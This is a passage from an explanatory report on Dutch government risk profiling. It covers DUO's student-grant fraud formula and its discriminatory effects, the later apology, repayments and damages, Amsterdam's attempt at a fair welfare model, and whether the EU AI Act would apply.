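In 2019 students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score (a ratio of 0.9). By then most recipients were MBO students, so the education factor separated them less. But the main reason was the unknown category, which held 11,260 of the 50,230 recipients; about 71% of those 11,260 had a non-European background.

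The result reverses when students in the unknown category are left out. Based on the addendum's counts, about 48% of the remaining students with a non-European background were high risk, compared with 34% of the others. Staff rarely picked anyone from the unknown category, so a score of zero did protect the students in it. Across all recipients, students with a non-European background were still 3.6 times as likely to be picked as those of Dutch origin. An auditor who checked only the formula's overall high-risk rates that year would have missed this disparity.

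### PwC's test

PwC had tried to measure bias before the data on origin became available. It used the 80% rule, which American government agencies have applied to selection procedures since 1978. The rule divides the majority's chance of being picked by the minority's, and a result below 80% counts as a sign of disproportionate disadvantage.

PwC had no individual data, so it compared students from neighbourhoods where many residents have a migration background with students from neighbourhoods where few do. It concluded that it could not be fully certain that DUO had treated like cases alike. Algorithm Audit had also considered using neighbourhood data but rejected it because students often differ from their neighbours. The later figures leave much less doubt. The ratio of 2.0 for the score corresponds to 50% on PwC's scale, and the ratio of 6.2 for manual selection to 16%.

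### Did the formula predict misuse?

In January 2024 DUO's director-general, Harmen Harmsma, called the risk profile simple and effective but conceded that it needed a better statistical basis. Both points came from the first report by Algorithm Audit, which called risk profiling effective but found too little evidence for two of the three criteria.

DUO's selected checks found misuse about ten times as often as random checks did. Selected checks found it in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, compared with 3.6% in 2014 and 3.8% in 2017 for random checks. This is evidence that the whole process, including the staff's desk research, was effective, but it doesn't show how much the formula contributed.

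The random samples are a better test of the formula, because DUO had chosen those students without using it.

| Random sample | Misuse among high-risk students | Misuse among all others |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, all types of education | 7 of 49 (14.3%) | 7 of 338 (2.1%) |
| 2017, MBO only | 2 of 111 (1.8%) | 9 of 182 (4.9%) |

In 2014, students with higher risk scores did have more misuse than those with lower scores. In 2017 they had less, although the difference was small enough to be chance. The population had changed between the two tests, because from 2015 until 2023 new students could get the grant only in MBO. DUO considered changing the formula in response, but left it as it was. So for most of the time DUO used the formula, it was ranking a population in which the only random test found no evidence that the formula worked.

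Algorithm Audit tested the criteria one by one and found mixed support for them. In 2014 MBO 3-4 students misused the grant significantly more often than university students, but no other difference between types of education was significant in either sample. The age pattern in 2014 was the opposite of what the formula assumed, with misuse by 1 of 139 students under 21 and 13 of 248 older students. Distance from the parents' home had the strongest support. Ten of the 14 cases in 2014 involved students living up to 1 km or 2–5 km from their parents, and there were none among the 137 students living more than 50 km away. But in 2017 there was no misuse among the 52 students living within 2 km.

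These tests could easily miss a real relationship because the two samples had only 14 and 11 cases, and Algorithm Audit recommended a larger sample. But the burden was on DUO to provide evidence for treating students differently. Type of education is probably the hardest criterion to defend, since it was a strong proxy for origin and had little proven value as a predictor.

### Finding the group without data on origin

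Few agencies can ask a statistics office to match their files with countries of birth, so Holstege and colleagues re-audited the formula in 2025 with a method that does not need such data. Their program starts with all students in one group and repeatedly splits the group in which the high-risk label varies most, putting students with similar education, age and distance together. The researchers set aside 20% of the students to test whether the differences between groups also held for students the program had not used to form them.

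The program divided the 214,599 students with a known risk category in 2014 into three clusters. The first consisted entirely of university students, most of whom lived far from their parents, and 3% were high risk. In the second, 19% were high risk. The third included many MBO students and others living close to home, and 50% were high risk. The researchers brought in the official statistics only after the clusters were formed. The estimated shares of students with a non-European background were 10%, 17% and 41% respectively.

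The method found the disadvantaged group, but it could not show that the disadvantage was related to origin. That required official statistics, or at least someone who knew which students attend MBO courses and live near their parents. An auditor who had read DUO's formula could have guessed much of the result, because the method sorted students by the same three traits that DUO had used to score them. The method would be more useful for decisions made without a written formula, such as the choices DUO's staff made from the list, but Holstege and colleagues applied it only to the score.

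## What was put right, and what replaced the two systems?

The Dutch state is repaying DUO's students and has promised them damages, a process it expects to last until 2030. DUO now randomly selects students to check while it tries to design a new risk model. Rotterdam stopped developing a successor to its model in June 2023. That month, Amsterdam began a live pilot of a welfare model designed to be fair. The results are a useful test of whether such a system can be repaired.

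### The apology

On 1 March 2024, education minister Dijkgraaf sent parliament PwC's findings, concluded that DUO's checks had indirectly discriminated and apologised on behalf of the government. According to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, PwC found evidence from as early as 2010 that DUO staff mainly picked MBO students with foreign-sounding surnames. Nobody changed the model, and Dijkgraaf told MPs that officials had assumed a system could not discriminate by origin if origin was not one of its inputs, which he called naive.

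In the Tweede Kamer debate *Fraudebestrijding door DUO* on 21 March 2024, Dijkgraaf apologised for a carelessly designed process and for the unequal chance of a home visit, which had affected MBO students as well as students with a migration background. Beckerman, a Socialist Party MP, asked why he did not also apologise to students whom DUO had wrongly accused. Dijkgraaf answered that the researchers had not examined individual files.

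According to his figures on wrong decisions, DUO had reclaimed 10,617 grants over eleven years. It had upheld objections from 1,622 students, and another 587 had won on appeal, so about one in five of the students who had to repay had already won at least part of their case.

### From discrimination to void decisions

The apology did not cancel any debts, but a court ruling on 29 October 2024 provided legal grounds for doing so. In one student's appeal, the Overijssel district court ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully because it had selected the student through a discriminatory process. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled its decision.

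Bruins, Dijkgraaf's successor, expected other judges to agree, and explained why in a letter to parliament published by the Ministerie van OCW. DUO had never validated its criteria or properly evaluated the selection process, so it could not justify the disadvantage to some groups. Unjustified indirect discrimination breaches a fundamental right. Based on earlier rulings of the Centrale Raad van Beroep, the highest court for benefit disputes, Bruins concluded that judges would exclude the home-visit reports and neighbours' statements that resulted from such a selection. DUO had no other evidence of where the students had lived, and it cannot now check where someone was living in 2015, so the fines and repayment demands had no basis.

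This argument also applies to students of Dutch origin whom DUO selected in the same way, because it does not depend on a student's own background or on whether the student really lived at the registered address.

A DUO decision normally becomes final if the student does not object or loses the appeal, and DUO then has to reconsider it only if there are new facts. Bruins thought the findings about discrimination counted as new facts, since students could not have raised them earlier. About 80 cases were still pending, and 23 students had asked DUO to reopen closed ones. Bruins did not wait for more rulings because acting first would be cheaper and he did not want to make students go to court for a result he already expected.

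On 11 November 2024 he announced that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the old selection process between 2012 and June 2023. This affects about 10,000 students. Those who lost the out-of-home grant but stayed registered at the same address will also receive the grant they missed.

That month, the Data Protection Authority also announced its own finding. According to the trade magazine Computable, it considered DUO's use of the algorithm discriminatory and its processing of personal data therefore unlawful. In remarks quoted in PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024), the authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, stressed that the ban on discrimination covers any unjustified distinction between people, not only those based on traits like origin or religion. On that view, DUO also wronged MBO students of Dutch origin when it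 gave them extra points for their type of education.

### Repaying people who had cheated

Bruins conceded that DUO would also repay students who had deliberately misused the grant, and called this socially undesirable. The objection is serious, because many of DUO's findings of misuse were probably correct. But the successful objections and appeals show that others were wrong, and DUO can no longer use the visit reports to distinguish the correct findings from the incorrect ones. Without the repayments, the state would have kept money it had taken on the basis of unlawful evidence.

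The ministry set aside €61 million, with about €47 million for students (an average of roughly €4,700 each) and €14 million for administration. The money was left over from the reintroduction of the basic student grant.

### How far repayment has got

The first payments went out in February 2025, before the Senate had approved the budget. Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) reports that several dozen people shared €200,000. The recipients were from a small group who had already asked DUO to reconsider, according to the Ministerie van OCW's internal note *Herzieningsverzoeken controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2025).

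DUO finished analysing the roughly 10,000 files in the summer of 2025 and started the main round of repayments in September, beginning with the simplest cases. The more complicated ones include those where the former student is behind on a student loan or has already won part of an objection, or where DUO has no current contact details. The Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026), a progress report from June, does not give the number of completed cases. The ministry expects to finish reversing the decisions in 2028, sixteen years after the first one.

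Repayment could also have caused problems for former students now on welfare, because a lump sum can count against their benefit. The government therefore added DUO's repayments to a list of exempt payments in the welfare rules, according to the official gazette, Staatscourant (2025).

Getting the money back does not make up for years of debt or stress. In April 2026 education minister Rianne Letschert accepted that the state was liable for the damage as well. The Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) sets out what each group can get:

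| Group | Approximate size | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Visited, then fined or told to repay (2012–2023) | 10,000 | €2,000 plus statutory interest, or an individual assessment |
| Visited, with no financial consequences (2012–2023) | 12,000 | €500 |
| Visited during the pilots (2009–2012) | At most 4,000 | €500 or €2,000, but only if they contact DUO |

Students who choose an individual assessment permanently give up the fixed €2,000 offer and may end up with less. They have to prove their losses, and their past conduct may count against them. Students who accept the €2,000 give up any further claim. The government will pay for independent legal advice on this choice.

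DUO itself will handle the claims, although some affected students doubted that it would be objective. Letschert argued that one organisation could settle the repayment and the damages together. She planned to start after the summer of 2026 and finish in 2030. The scheme will cost an estimated €80 million, about half of it for administration.

### Random checks and the next DUO process

Since June 2023 DUO has chosen students for home visits by random sample. By the March 2024 debate it had checked 356 students. It found that 244 lived at their registered address and ten did not. It could not tell for another 52 because they were absent or did not cooperate. Dijkgraaf gave no result for the remaining 50. Among the students with a clear result, 3.9% were misusing the grant, close to the rates in the random samples of 2014 and 2017.

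DUO has also changed the visits. Students now get a letter beforehand, and DUO asks them afterwards how the inspectors behaved. It hears the student's side before deciding, whereas in the past students usually had to file an objection to be heard. Announced visits are less intrusive, but they give a student who lives elsewhere time to prepare.

The ministry wants to use home visits only after milder measures have failed. The first is a preventive warning on the application screen, which now tells students that DUO may check their address. The second is to ask for written proof, such as a rental contract. In a 2025 pilot, DUO asked a random group for such proof, and a large share sent something. These checks will become permanent, but in June 2026 the ministry was still deciding what to do when the proof is unconvincing. It hopes to have the full process running during the 2026/27 academic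 year, after an outside review.

In a February 2026 briefing, included in the Ministerie van OCW's *Verzendversie Kamerbrief schadeafhandeling CUB* (2026), officials told the minister that it would be several years before they knew whether DUO could use a risk model again, because of the many privacy and algorithm safeguards. DUO also lacks reliable data. It was building a secure environment for analysing its old checks, but most of those came from the discriminatory selection. Random checks produce better data, but slowly. If 4% of students misuse the grant, 1,000 visits will find only about 40 cases, which is not many for testing several criteria and comparing groups.

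### Rotterdam's position

The DUO decisions leave open whether Rotterdam owes anything to the people its model flagged. A recipient who lost benefits after a re-examination could try the argument that succeeded in Overijssel, particularly since the city has called its language inputs an unacceptable proxy for migration background. But this would probably be a harder case than the one against DUO, because the recipient would first have to show that the model, rather than one of the city's other methods, had selected them, and the city could repeat its argument that re-examinations are not fraud checks.

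### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid the problems Rotterdam had run into. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find more incorrect applications among them, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the attempt. The newsroom requested the code and documents in January 2023, and the city handed them over immediately.

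The model screened new applications for welfare, whereas Rotterdam's had ranked existing recipients. It used 15 inputs, compared with Rotterdam's 315, and none of them directly recorded gender or ethnic background. It was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input so that staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

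As in Rotterdam, the training data came from past investigations. Officials had labelled more than half of the cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

Amsterdam then had to decide what fairness meant. These are the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

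| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on the first three measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose to equalise the second measure, the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

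Equalising that measure does not equalise the others. The third measure, the false positive rate, is

false positive rate = false positive share / (1 − b),

where b is the share of the group that really needs investigation. The table implies that b was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, at least according to the city's labels. If the city had brought the false positive share to 15% in both groups, the false positive rates would have been about 28% and 37%. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in their file would still have been more likely to face an investigation.

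The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Overall the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the opposite among the other cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicion and non-Western nationality, and the gap in false positive share nearly disappeared. But the gap in how often a flag was wrong grew, and full-time parents fared worse relative to other applicants than before.

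From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all new applications. The bias had reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely than men. Investigations increased, but the share that found a problem barely changed. In late November the city announced it was shelving the project.

The extra investigations probably happened because the model was trained on data in which half the cases were suspicious, which makes a model flag too many people when few are. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening and the city had no comparison group from the same months. The city also ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself, for privacy reasons, and could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier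 results.

Amsterdam's three-month pilot shows that a correction which works on old cases may fail on new ones. That is a problem for DUO, which plans to design a model with data from its old checks. Amsterdam found the problem within months, whereas DUO used its formula for eleven years. A single short pilot can't show that a fair model is impossible.

### Should agencies profile at all?

The ministers' best argument is that random checks disturb many honest people. If 4% of students misuse the grant, DUO has to make about 25 random visits to find one case, whereas its old selection process needed fewer than three. Dijkgraaf told MPs that random checks were rather ineffective and would cause a lot of nuisance. After MPs passed a motion to keep risk-based checks possible, Bruins wrote that such checks seemed necessary, provided they made only justified distinctions. Deterrence matters too,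 since research for the ministry suggests that students who think a check is unlikely may be more tempted to claim the higher grant.

However, nobody has yet built a profile for DUO that meets Bruins's condition, and a lawful profile may be less efficient than the old process.

Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, published in November 2024, argues that the law should prohibit agencies from using risk profiling unless they can guarantee non-discrimination and have safeguards for other rights. DUO's history supports applying this test before a profile is used. Employees and lawyers raised concerns between 2010 and 2023, but these did not lead to a proper investigation, and courts apparently did not look into the profile until October 2024.

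Amnesty International also considers the extra points for vocational students to be discrimination by socio-economic status, which the government has not explicitly acknowledged. It criticises both the government and the Data Protection Authority for not testing the criteria fully against each protected ground, which leaves other agencies unsure what is allowed. Amnesty International and Bruins would both accept a profile that was shown not to discriminate, but Amnesty International wants binding rules, while the ministry has mainly promised outside reviews and regular tests.

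The State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which the government set up after the childcare-benefits scandal, went further in its final report of June 2026 and advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services, according to Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026). The commission said agencies should check people at random or check everyone, which is easier to explain and carries less risk of discrimination. If the government insists on profiling, the commission wants it to prove first that this is necessary and proportionate, and to test for discriminatory effects. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* also reports the commission's argument that avoiding profiling reduces the risk of large repair bills. For example, repayment and damages in the DUO case will together cost about €141 million, three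 times the €47 million that the state is returning to students.

The ministers' objection to random selection is strongest when every check is a home visit. Sending in a rental contract is much less of a burden, so DUO could ask many more students, perhaps all of them, for one and visit only those whose papers leave real doubt. This would miss students with convincing false papers. It could also create a new inequality, since students who legitimately live with an aunt or a brother may not have a contract to send. DUO would need to check for this inequality, but it would have a specific reason for each visit and would not need a profile.

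### Would the EU AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, after both systems had stopped, so it never applied to either. The Act would cover a similar system built today only if it met the Act's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer from its input how to produce an output. Rotterdam's model learned its rules from data and would clearly qualify. DUO's formula probably would not, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Amnesty International considered the matter unclear in November 2024 and wants separate rules for any profiling the Act does not cover.

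The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A model like Rotterdam's would probably count as high-risk even if a city used it only to choose whom to interview. The Act exempts some systems that do preparatory work, but not if they profile people. It is less certain whether a student grant counts as an essential benefit.

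Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Public bodies must also register their use of these systems and assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. They should be in force on either timetable if DUO introduces a machine-learning model several years from now. Another handwritten points formula may again fall outside the Act, although the ban on discrimination and the privacy rules that DUO broke would still apply.
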